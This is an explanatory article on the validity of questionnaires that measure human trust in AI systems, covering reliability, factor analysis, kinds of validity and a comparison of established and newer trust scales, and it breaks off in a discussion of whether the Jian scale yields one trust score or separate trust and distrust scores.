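# Validity problems in questionnaires that measure human trust and comfort with AI

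## What these questionnaires measure and how validity is tested

Researchers who study how people use artificial intelligence often want to know whether users trust a system, find it human-like or feel safe with it. They cannot observe these states directly, so they usually use a questionnaire. Participants rate a series of statements or adjectives, and the researchers turn the ratings into a score, most often an average. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, provides methods for checking whether the score measures what the researchers think it measures.

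In an invented but ordinary example, a company adds explanations to its AI assistant, and a study reports that users' trust rose from 4.6 to 5.2 on a 7-point scale. This result shows that people trust the assistant more only if three conditions hold. The questions must measure trust rather than, say, how pleasant the assistant is. The answers must all reflect the same thing, because an average of answers about two different things describes neither. Users who saw the explanations and users who did not must understand the questions in the same way. Predicting that users will also accept more of the assistant's advice requires comparing scores with behaviour. Even these checks would not show whether the increase is desirable, since the assistant may not be reliable enough to justify the extra trust.

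A *construct* is something psychologists want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as trust or perceived safety. An *item* is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. Many trust questionnaires use agreement scales, also called Likert scales. The participant reads an item such as "I am confident in the AI" and picks a number, typically from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. In a paired-adjective scale, or semantic differential, the participant instead marks a point between two opposite words. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used a semantic differential called the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, whose sixteen pairs include competent–incompetent, honest–dishonest and considerate–inconsiderate.

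Both formats produce ordered numbers, so a 6 is more than a 5. Averaging them also assumes that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, which the order alone doesn't establish. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add that a Likert score reduces trust to one simple value, which may miss how trust depends on context and changes over time.

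*Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires, as cited in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). Many researchers write their own questionnaires. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) found that 74 of the 128 most cited articles on the subject used a standardised questionnaire, while in 35 the researchers wrote their own items. The most popular source was the Jian scale, a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general, but only 17 articles used it. The others drew on 51 different sources, most of which appeared only once or twice. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) covered 23 studies, of which 16 ran surveys, and 12 of those used a questionnaire the researchers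 had developed themselves. Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore have asked people quite different questions.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Most researchers on trust in AI adopt a definition from work on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This matters for study design because, according to Kohn and colleagues, trust becomes relevant only when the person is unsure how the machine will perform and has something at risk. A participant who has nothing to lose when rating an assistant's answers to quiz questions may be reporting little more than an opinion of its competence.

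An invented example separates the neighbouring concepts. A bookkeeper uses an AI assistant to sort invoices and will have to answer for any mistakes.

- Her *trust* is her expectation that the assistant will sort the invoices correctly, although she cannot check them all.
- *Trustworthiness* is a property of the assistant: it sorts 95 invoices in 100 correctly, for instance, and flags the ones it cannot read. Her own judgement that it is competent is *perceived trustworthiness*.
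- *Reliance* is what she does, such as approving a batch without opening it.
- *Calibration* is the match between her trust and what the assistant can do. If she expects no errors at all, she overtrusts it. If she expects errors in every second invoice, her trust falls short.

Trust and reliance do not always match. The bookkeeper may approve a batch she has doubts about because the deadline is in ten minutes. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. They treat trust as the attitude in a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all come in after the attitude has formed. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine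 it, so a questionnaire can measure trust accurately and still predict behaviour badly.

Calibration matters more than the level of trust because too much trust and too little can both cause harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Both cases fall short of *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Lee and See also distinguish calibration from *resolution*, the precision with which a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in a system raises trust only slightly. A rise in a trust score from 4.6 to 5.2 could therefore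 follow a big improvement in the assistant, a small one, or just a friendlier tone.

A score on a 7-point scale also cannot show calibration by itself, because a trust rating of 5.2 and an accuracy of 95% have no common unit. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users and an AI system for detecting skin cancer, therefore asked people to estimate the system's accuracy as well as rate their trust, then compared their answers with the system's measured performance. An accuracy estimate can be compared directly with that performance, but it does not replace the trust rating because it is a belief rather than an attitude.

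Published studies often confuse trust with reliance or trustworthiness. In his dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Scharowski gives the example of Lai and Tan (2019), whose definition of trust, the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction, describes reliance. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, found a "problematic conflation" between measuring trust, a psychological state, and measuring trustworthiness, a property of systems.

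Many questionnaire items also cause confusion because they concern the system rather than the person's attitude towards it. An influential model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman lists ability, benevolence and integrity as the grounds on which one party judges another worthy of trust, and Kohn and colleagues observe that several items of the Jian scale correspond closely to these three. Someone who agrees that a system is dependable has judged its trustworthiness, but she may or may not be willing to put her own work at risk by relying on it.

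Researchers who agree that trust is an attitude still differ on what it consists of. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 journal articles and sorted their definitions and items into cognitive trust, based on evidence of competence and predictability, and affective trust, based on feelings of security and attachment. They suggest that affective trust may matter more for human-like systems that people use constantly, and cognitive trust more where the risk is high. If they are right, an item like "I can trust the assistant" could measure mainly affective trust in a companion app and mainly cognitive trust in a medical tool.

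### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Any single answer contains some random error, because a participant may misread a word or have had a bad experience with the assistant that morning. Researchers therefore average several items for each construct, so that these errors tend to cancel out. *Reliability* is the consistency of the resulting score. It can be understood as the share of the differences between people's scores that does not come from such errors. If the reliability is 0.90 and the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores among users) is, for illustration, 1.2 points, the typical error in one person's score is 1.2 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 0.38 points. If that person's score changes by 0.6 points between two sittings, the change is hard to tell from noise, since both scores contain error. Averaging the scores of several hundred people removes most of this error.

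Repeating the questionnaire after some weeks is one way to estimate reliability, but most studies collect trust ratings only once. They rely instead on *internal consistency*, the degree to which the items correlate with one another. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how far two sets of answers rise and fall together.) The customary summary is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with a mean inter-item correlation of r,

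alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the standardised version of alpha. Cronbach's own version uses covariances instead of correlations, and the two versions give the same value when all items have the same variance. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.70 or 0.80 as good enough.

Coefficient alpha increases with the number of items as well as with the correlation between them. In *What Is Coefficient Alpha*, Cortina (1993) shows that a three-item scale needs a mean correlation of 0.57 to reach an alpha of 0.80, while a ten-item scale needs only 0.28. He also objects to any fixed threshold, because the reliability a researcher needs depends on the decision being made. A university admissions test may separate candidates who score 450 and 750 very well but be useless for separating those who score 749 and 750.

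Alpha has a second limitation, and it bears directly on trust questionnaires. Suppose, in an invented example, that a 12-item questionnaire contains six items on whether the assistant is competent and six on whether the company behind it means well. Items in the same cluster correlate at 0.7, items from different clusters at 0.3. Twelve items form 66 pairs, of which 30 lie within a cluster and 36 run between clusters. The mean correlation is therefore

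r = (30 × 0.7 + 36 × 0.3) / 66 ≈ 0.48

and alpha is 12 × 0.48 / (1 + 11 × 0.48), or about 0.92. Most journals would accept that as excellent. Yet the questionnaire measures two things, and many users who think highly of the assistant will think poorly of the company. Cortina worked out a more extreme case: twelve items in two clusters that correlate at 0.70 within each cluster and not at all between them still give an alpha of 0.85.

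If the opening study had used the invented questionnaire, the average over all twelve items could rise by 0.6 because every item rose by 0.6, or because the six competence items rose by 1.2 and the six items about the company did not change. The company would draw different lessons from these two results, but neither the average nor alpha distinguishes them.

Some researchers report omega alongside or instead of alpha. Omega does not assume that all items reflect the construct equally strongly. But researchers must decide how many constructs the items reflect before computing omega, so it cannot replace a check of that number. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* describes internal consistency as necessary but not sufficient for items to measure a single construct, and suggests factor analysis to test whether they do.

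### Factor analysis and fit indices

*Factor analysis* uses the correlations between items to infer how many constructs, called factors, could have produced them. If six items rise and fall together and six others rise and fall together separately from the first group, two factors are the natural explanation. The method also gives each item a *loading*, a number that shows how strongly the item is associated with a factor.

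In *exploratory* factor analysis, the researcher does not decide in advance which items belong together. The adjective pairs of the Muenster inventory, for example, fall into three factors: expertise, integrity and benevolence. The pair qualified–unqualified has a loading of 0.83 on expertise, while helpful–hindering has only 0.37. People's answers about helpfulness evidently depend on more than how expert they think an adviser is, so a researcher who adapts the inventory for an AI assistant should check that pair.

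*Confirmatory* factor analysis starts with a model, such as "one factor lies behind all twelve items", and compares the correlations it implies with those in the data. In the two-cluster example, a one-factor model with equal loadings implies the same correlation for all 66 pairs of items. The best single value is 0.48, which is 0.22 too low within the clusters and 0.18 too high between them, so the one-factor model fails even though the questionnaire's alpha looked excellent. A two-factor model with loadings of about 0.84 and a correlation of about 0.43 between the factors reproduces every correlation exactly.

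Real data never match a model exactly, so researchers summarise the mismatch with fit indices. Scharowski and colleagues took the cut-offs below from the statisticians Hu and Bentler. The descriptions follow *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument*, a study of a health questionnaire.

| Index | What it expresses | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | How much better the model fits than one in which the items have nothing in common | 0.95 or higher |
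| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | The size of the mismatch, with an adjustment for the model's complexity | below 0.06 |
| SRMR (standardised root mean residual) | The typical gap between actual and implied correlations | 0.08 or lower |

The one-factor model of the two-cluster example has an SRMR of about 0.18, more than twice the limit. Papers usually also report a chi-square test, but with several hundred participants it rejects almost any model, so most authors give it little weight.

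Researchers trust the cut-offs for fit indices more than they should. Methodologists set these cut-offs by generating artificial data from a known model, fitting both correct and deliberately wrong models to the data, and recording the values that each index takes, as *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* describes. A cut-off that separates correct from wrong models in those simulations may not do so for a questionnaire with a different number of items, weaker loadings or lopsided answers. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, conclude from a large simulation that researchers should give up fixed cut-offs altogether, but this has not become common practice. Readers of trust studies can usually learn more from a comparison of rival models on the same data than from a single CFI of 0.94 or 0.96. Scharowski and colleagues made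 such a comparison for the Jian scale and found that two factors fitted better than one.

An exploratory analysis picks up chance patterns in its sample, so researchers should confirm a new questionnaire's structure with a different group of people. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that many trust scales lack this second sample, an adequate number of participants, or a test of measurement invariance. Measurement invariance means that items relate to the construct in the same way in every group being compared.

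### Kinds of validity

Factor analysis can establish that six items measure one thing, but not that the thing is trust. To establish that, researchers need evidence of *validity*, which comes in several kinds.

A questionnaire has *content validity* if its items cover the whole construct and nothing else. Under Lee and See's definition, a trust questionnaire with items only about accuracy leaves out vulnerability, while one that includes "I enjoy talking to the assistant" also measures liking. Researchers judge content validity by comparing the items with the definition, often with the help of experts. Statistics can't replace this comparison, which is also the easiest validity check for readers to repeat if the published study includes its items.

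*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car, and asked them to complete the Jian scale and a second questionnaire about trust in the particular situation. Scores on the Jian scale's trust items correlated at 0.85 with scores on the second questionnaire. This convergence is strong, perhaps too strong for the two questionnaires to be measuring different things. The researchers take the gap between 0.85 and 1 as a sign that they do, but measurement error alone would keep the correlation below 1.

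*Discriminant validity*, which some papers call divergent validity, requires that a trust score not correlate too highly with measures of something else. In the same study, trust correlated at 0.41 with positive mood. People in a good mood gave somewhat higher trust ratings, but the trust items clearly measured more than mood. A correlation of 0.85 would have made it hard to call the score a measure of trust.

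*Criterion validity* is the relation between a score and an outcome that it ought to predict. For trust, the obvious outcome is reliance: people with higher scores should accept the assistant's advice more often or check it less. Much of the published evidence does not measure reliance. Scharowski and colleagues tested criterion validity by comparing ratings of well-behaved systems with ratings of failing ones, and this difference accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores. But the failures were glaring (the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5000), and the participants only watched. The result shows that trust scores reflect an obvious failure, but not whether a rise of 0.6 points goes with any change in what users do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, reports that the Jian scale and a short form of it predict people's *intention*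 to rely on a system. Intention is also self-reported, and the review notes that such scores are not direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly. Studies that record behaviour have more mixed results.

Calling a questionnaire "validated" is imprecise, because the evidence supports a particular interpretation of its scores, for a particular purpose and group of people, and may not apply in a new study. To use its trust scores to choose between two designs of the explanation, the company in the opening example would need items about trust, a sensible way to combine them, and users who interpret them the same way under both designs. To use the same scores to decide that employees no longer need to double-check the assistant's work, it would need evidence that the scores predict checking, that people check less only where the assistant is reliable, and that the errors they miss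 are tolerable. An alpha of 0.92 and a good CFI would provide almost none of the evidence needed for that second decision.

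## Choosing a questionnaire for trust in AI

Researchers should decide what they want to learn before looking at any questionnaire. The company in the opening example wants to know whether explanations change how users regard its assistant, so it needs a measure of *trust in one system now*, which can rise or fall with a new design. To learn whether explanations also win over people who are wary of machines in general, it needs a measure of *propensity to trust*, a person's general tendency to trust machines. To find out what to improve, it needs a measure of *perceived trustworthiness*, with separate questions about qualities such as competence, privacy and honesty.

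Propensity to trust is a poor outcome measure because a general tendency should stay much the same when an interface changes. It is more useful for explaining why people differ. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of AI that turns ordinary questions into database queries, measured propensity with a six-item questionnaire by Merritt and colleagues, and trust in the particular system with the Jian scale. Propensity and trust in a particular system overlap only partly. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave 385 people health advice from an AI. Participants' scores on the Jian scale correlated at 0.42 with their scores on a propensity questionnaire, so propensity accounted for about 18% of the variance in Jian scores.

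When the questions are asked also affects what they measure. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, asked 403 US adults to rate their trust in a new chatbot after reading a description of it but before talking to it. Those ratings express an expectation, whereas the same items asked after a conversation would express a judgement based on experience. Kohn and colleagues warn that a trust questionnaire may miss an experiment's effect, or give results that others cannot replicate, because it measures a different facet of trust from the one the researchers intended.

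### Why a scale's name is a poor guide

A questionnaire called a "trust scale" may measure any of these constructs. The *jingle fallacy* is the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Researchers have used all four items below to measure trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, used the last one.

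| Item | Origin | What agreement expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | Merritt's propensity questionnaire | A general tendency |
| "The system is dependable" | Jian scale | A judgement of trustworthiness |
| "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" | TAIGHA | An attitude to one piece of advice |
| "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied" | McKnight's trust scales, adapted | An intention to rely |

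Someone can distrust machines in general and still find her navigation system dependable, so a score that averages items about both is hard to interpret. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look up health information, combined eleven items into one "general trust" score. The items covered beliefs about AI assistants as well as intentions to rely on them, share information with them and follow their advice. A participant who thinks highly of a chatbot but would never tell it about her symptoms could get the same middling score as someone who is lukewarm about everything.

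The *jangle fallacy* is the assumption that two measures differ because their names do. For example, the wording of items about honesty hardly varies across the following five papers, although the constructs have different names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) and *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), which concerns an assistant built into an online platform, each included an item about honesty. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) included truthfulness, and *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) included honesty in a general scale of paired adjectives.

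| Study | Wording | Name of the construct |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | "I would characterise the AI system as honest" | Subjective reliance |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | "The advisor was honest" | Perceived trustworthiness |
| *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* | "This AI assistant is honest" | Integrity, a part of trust |
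| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | "is truthful" | Moral trust |
| Shang and colleagues | dishonest–honest | Cognitive trust |

"Subjective reliance" is the most misleading of these names, because reliance is a behaviour and a rating of honesty doesn't measure behaviour. A reader who compared only the names might conclude that one design affects reliance and another affects trust, even though participants in both studies answered much the same question.

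*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2024) maps the terms in different questionnaires on trust in automation onto one another. Some terms are easy to match, such as "ability", "performance" and "technical competence", which all refer to how well a system does its job. Others are disputed. Shang and colleagues point out that one research team counted benevolence and integrity as affective trust, while another counted them as cognitive trust. Data can help show whether differently named factors are distinct. In the chatbot study by Liu and colleagues, the factors for benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, and the researchers treated them as one.

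### Six established questionnaires

The table below covers six questionnaires that newcomers are likely to encounter. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire is based on a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions. Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale has five factors with five items each, according to *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025). Hoffman and colleagues proposed their scale for explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is well known in research on robots and separates moral trust from trust in performance.

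| Questionnaire | Intended construct | Items | Sample item | How the researchers built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Trust in an automated system | 12 | "I am wary of the system" | Grouped words that people link with trust, then wrote statements |
| Madsen and Gregor | Trust in a computer system, including attachment to it | 25 | A sense of loss if the system became unavailable (paraphrase) | Proposed factors in a structured group exercise, then compared them with earlier research |
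| Körber | Trust in automation and what shapes it | 19 | "The developers take my well-being seriously" | Selected items with factor analysis, then added two more |
| Hoffman | Trust in an AI tool that explains its outputs | 8 | "I am wary of the tool" | Adapted items from earlier questionnaires |
| MDMT | Moral trust and performance trust | 10 in the study of flattering chatbots | "has integrity", "is capable" | Chose adjectives from research on social and moral judgement |
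| Merritt | Propensity to trust machines | 6 | "For the most part I distrust machines" | Wrote statements about machines in general |

Only two of Körber's 19 items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", are plainly about trust in the system being studied. The others cover its competence, predictability and developers, as well as the participant's experience with similar systems and her general tendency to trust. An average over all 19 would be higher for someone who had used similar systems before, whatever she thought of this one. Researchers who want to measure trust itself should score these groups of items separately.

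Madsen and Gregor's scale counts personal attachment as part of trust, which is questionable because people can miss a convenient tool they don't trust. Larasati and colleagues asked 53 people to rate how important 18 statements would be to them in a health app. Only the statement about a sense of loss fell below the midpoint, with a mean of 3.0 out of 7. They also report that the original scale had an alpha above 0.94 but poor criterion validity, meaning that its scores were consistent but predicted other measures poorly.

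### How the Jian scale came about

Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their questionnaire from words that people associate with trust and distrust. Participants rated how strongly each word related to trust, and they compared pairs of words for similarity. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which sorts items into groups by similarity, and a method related to factor analysis. They used the resulting groups to write twelve statements, such as "The system has integrity".

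Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University, which collects questionnaires on human-robot interaction, criticize the final step in developing the Jian scale. They object that the original paper doesn't report how the words became statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication. Even if people rate "familiar" as close in meaning to trust, those who know a particular system better don't necessarily trust it more. "I am familiar with the system" is one of the twelve items, but a pilot may be very familiar with a warning system that she has learned to ignore. The reviewers also think that the word groups match those for trust between people, which may be why the scale contains "deceptive" and "underhanded".

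The HRI Scale Database uses thirteen criteria to rate how well the original publication of each questionnaire documents its development. The Jian scale meets six, for a rating of 46%. Körber's questionnaire meets eight, for 62%, according to the database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*.

| Criterion | Jian | Körber |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the construct | No | Yes |
| Final items capture that definition | No | No |
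| Explains where the items came from | Yes | Yes |
| Has ten participants for each initial item | No | No |
| Includes a factor analysis or similar | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the choice of the number of factors | Yes | Yes |
| Gives all initial items | Yes | No |
| Gives loadings or similar values for all items | No | Yes |
| Describes the removal of items | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the final items | Yes | No |
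| Tests the factor structure again | No | No |
| Reports reliability | No | Yes |
| Reports a test of validity | No | Yes |

The percentages weight every criterion equally, so listing discarded items counts as much as testing validity. This understates the gap between the two questionnaires, because the Jian scale earns most of its points for documentation, whereas Körber reported reliability and validity. Körber also lost a point for not listing the final items, although they are available online.

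Researchers can still use a questionnaire whose original paper received a low rating if later research has supplied the missing evidence. Scharowski and colleagues have done much of this for the Jian scale, although their results favour using two scores instead of one. Researchers who choose the scale should justify it with studies like theirs rather than the original paper from 2000.

### Scales made for current AI

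Researchers have developed many new trust scales for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but these scales may not all need new items. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, researchers started with 63 items from six older scales, then held twelve interviews and two focus groups to find out what those items missed. Most of the ideas that came up matched an existing item, and only nine did not. The four scales below differ a good deal in what they add and how well their developers tested them.

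**Emotional and cognitive trust.** Shang and colleagues took adjectives from five older models of trust and turned them into 33 pairs of opposites. In their first study, 151 US participants read short descriptions of human or AI agents, such as a tutor or a self-driving taxi, and rated them. The researchers removed six pairs that did not clearly belong to one factor, leaving 18 for cognitive trust, such as unreliable–reliable, and nine for affective trust, such as apathetic–empathetic. In two further studies, 44 and 168 participants read conversations generated with ChatGPT. They rated warm versions differently from cold ones, and competent versions differently from less competent ones. In the larger of these studies, affective trust helped predict the answer to a single question about general trust, while the MDMT's moral items did not. This suggests that the scale adds something to the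 MDMT, at least for conversations about Wi-Fi trouble or conflicts with other people.

The evidence for two factors is weaker than the published fit indices suggest. The confirmatory analysis has 494 degrees of freedom, which matches a two-factor model of all 33 original pairs. A model of the final 27 pairs would have 323, so the analysis seems to have tested the 33-pair version. The first study also described agents as clearly good or clearly bad, which makes all the ratings rise and fall together and helps explain the alpha of 0.98 for cognitive trust. No participant in the three studies used an assistant to complete a task, so the studies provide no evidence about reliance.

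**Perceived trustworthiness of language models (PT-LLM-8).** Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, wrote one item for each of eight qualities, including accuracy, privacy, fairness and compliance with the law. They tested the items with 752 adults in the UK who used a language model almost daily or depended on one. They explored the factor structure in half the sample and tested it in the other half. A single factor fitted reasonably well (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09), but only after the researchers allowed some items to correlate beyond what that factor explained. Alpha was 0.90, and the items worked the same way for men and women.

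Yankouskaya and colleagues did not compare the scale with another trust questionnaire or with behaviour, and did not test it outside the UK or on people who rarely use language models. They wanted to separate perceived trustworthiness from trust, but every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will". The total score also hides a large difference between qualities that users can observe and those they can't. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave their model a mean of 7.9 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for handling personal data securely. The individual items are a better guide to what worries users, but each quality has only one item, so it is hard to separate real differences from measurement error.

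Larasati and colleagues developed a 16-item scale to measure trust attitudes among lay users of AI systems that predict cancer risk. They derived six factors from the literature and tested 18 statements in the survey of 53 people mentioned above. Based on a focus group with eight participants, they added two more factors, which cover whether an official body has certified the system and whether users keep control of their own decisions. Seven experts reviewed the enlarged set. The plan for the main survey was unusually thorough, with a confirmatory factor analysis, a repeat of the questionnaire to check stability over time, and tests of construct and criterion validity. The researchers conclude that the scale is reliable and valid.

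The early evidence needs careful reading, however, because participants in the first survey rated how *important* each statement was, not whether it was true of a system they had used. The alphas of 0.75 to 0.90 therefore show that people were consistent about what matters to them. This gap between rating importance and rating a system is similar to the one between words and statements in the Jian scale. Participants also read a fictional story about an AI that checks for early signs of cancer, so the instrument suits medical predictions better than a general chatbot.

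**Trust in AI health advice (TAIGHA).** Kopka and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model, definitions of trust and distrust, each with a cognitive side (expecting good or bad health outcomes) and an affective side (feeling at ease or uneasy). The model wrote 60 items. Software converted these into numbers representing their meaning, grouped similar ones, and removed items that were redundant or did not stay in one group, which left 28. Ten experts then rated each item's relevance, and the researchers kept the ten highest-rated, five for trust and five for distrust. The automatic check had rated the set of 28 as excellent, so the experts found weaknesses that the software had missed. Thirty lay people confirmed that the final items were clear.

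In the main test, the 385 UK participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, decided what kind of care to seek, saw advice from an AI and decided again. The two-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.07), and alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. Trust scores correlated at 0.67 with the Jian scale, modestly with following the advice, and hardly at all with unrelated measures such as mental effort. The two factors correlated at −0.84, so distrust was nearly the reverse of trust, although a one-factor model fitted worse. Kopka and colleagues did not test the scale in other countries or languages, or check whether its items work the same way across age groups or levels of education. They tested it only with fictional decisions and after a single piece of advice. The high correlations between items suggest that the scale measures something narrow, which makes it suitable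 for comparing two ways of presenting the same advice but less suitable for judging a health app as a whole.

For the company's general assistant, the Jian scale is a reasonable choice despite its origins, because researchers have tested it on AI systems and there are many published results to compare against. PT-LLM-8 is better suited to a survey of regular users. The scale by Shang and colleagues is better suited to a study of whether a warmer tone changes how people feel about an assistant. TAIGHA is the strongest candidate for a study of one piece of health advice.

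### Do questions about honesty and good intentions make sense?

Many of these questionnaires ask whether a system is honest, benevolent or deceptive. Some researchers think such questions make little sense for a machine. Larasati and colleagues argue that technology has no wants or purposes of its own, and they replaced benevolence with helpfulness. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully say whether a system that offers health advice "behaves in an underhanded manner", which is an item on the Jian scale. Kohn and colleagues make the milder claim that people and machines both have abilities, but integrity and benevolence apply less well to machines.

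Answers can also be ambiguous. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, participants rated an AI assistant 5.40 out of 7 on average for ability but only 4.14 for benevolence, close to the midpoint of 4. They may have found the assistant moderately caring, or many of them may have picked the midpoint because they could not see how the question applied. The benevolence items had an alpha of 0.91, but this measure of internal consistency cannot distinguish the two explanations, because participants who answer 4 to every item they find meaningless are also consistent.

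One reason to keep the questions about benevolence and integrity is that they can detect differences that questions about competence miss. Liu and colleagues told some participants that a chatbot came from an American company and others that it came from a Chinese one. People rated the "Chinese" chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on benevolence and integrity, but the same on competence. Participants evidently had something in mind when they answered, probably the people behind the chatbot, since they had not yet talked to it. Questions about competence alone would also be inadequate for studying flattery or manipulation.

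People may also understand "honest" differently when they apply it to a machine. In the ratings of AI agents that Shang and colleagues collected, dishonest–honest went together with reliability and competence rather than with warmth, so many participants may have taken "honest" to mean only that the AI gets its facts right. The researchers dropped six pairs, including insincere–sincere, malicious–benevolent and harmful–well-intentioned.

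Items about a language model's intentions can be useful even if the model has none, because they measure what people believe. But participants must be thinking of the same thing when they answer. If a study concerns the motives of the company behind an assistant, the items should name the company, as Körber's do when they refer to "the developers". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* combines the two approaches, with items on whether the system is honest and whether there were good intentions behind its development. Researchers can also add a "does not apply" option and report how many people choose it, to distinguish participants who had a neutral opinion from those to whom the question made no sense.

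## Scoring the most used trust scale: one score or two

The Jian scale contains seven items about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian, Bisantz and Drury considered trust and distrust opposite ends of one continuum. Researchers who follow them subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all twelve items. Others leave the distrust ratings as they are and report a separate average for trust and for distrust.

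In an invented example, two employees rate the same AI assistant. Anna has seen it do excellent work but has also caught it making up a source. She averages 5 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items. Ben has hardly used the assistant and stays near the middle, with averages of 4 and 3.6. Their totals are:

Anna: (7 × 5 + 5 × (8 − 5)) / 12 = 50 / 12 ≈ 4.17

Ben: (7 × 4 + 5 × (8 − 3.6)) / 12 = 50 / 12 ≈ 4.17

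Their employer might want to tell Anna which tasks the assistant does badly and give Ben more practice, but can't see from the total score that they need different help. This problem is more serious if users like Anna are common and if her two ratings express two separate attitudes.

### The evidence for a single continuum

Jian, Bisantz and Drury based the single score on a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) explain that this correlation came from the word ratings used to develop the scale, in which words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust.

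This correlation concerns the meanings of words, not people's opinions of a system, so it does not establish that someone who trusts a system more will distrust it less. A patient can be both hopeful and afraid before an operation, even though the two words are close to opposites.

The response scale also makes it questionable to reverse-score the distrust items. The scale runs from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "extremely", so reversing gives "not at all deceptive" the same value as "extremely dependable". A person who has never used an assistant might reasonably answer "not at all" to both items.

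### Early tests and the US Army re-analysis

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss published the first independent test of the scale's structure in 2008. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. According to Wright and colleagues, a model with two correlated factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a model with one factor or two uncorrelated factors. Perrig and colleagues found the same two factors in 2023 with an AI that estimated property values. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, that AI always worked well, so the study did not show how the scale works when a system fails.

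Wright and colleagues combined data from six US Army Research Laboratory studies. Participants in these studies supervised a self-driving vehicle in a simulation while an autonomous agent helped them find targets. They filled in the Jian scale after each trial. The researchers discarded questionnaires with the same answer to all twelve items, and those with largely the same answers to the trust and distrust items. This left 503 questionnaires from 91 people.

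Exploratory factor analysis again produced two factors. With the distrust items reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56 across all the questionnaires and at 0.69 when only one per person was included. If trust and distrust were a single continuum, these values should be close to 1. Wright and colleagues say the two-factor model fits well, but their chi-square test rejects it even in the smaller dataset (p = 0.010), so two factors do not explain all the correlations between items either.

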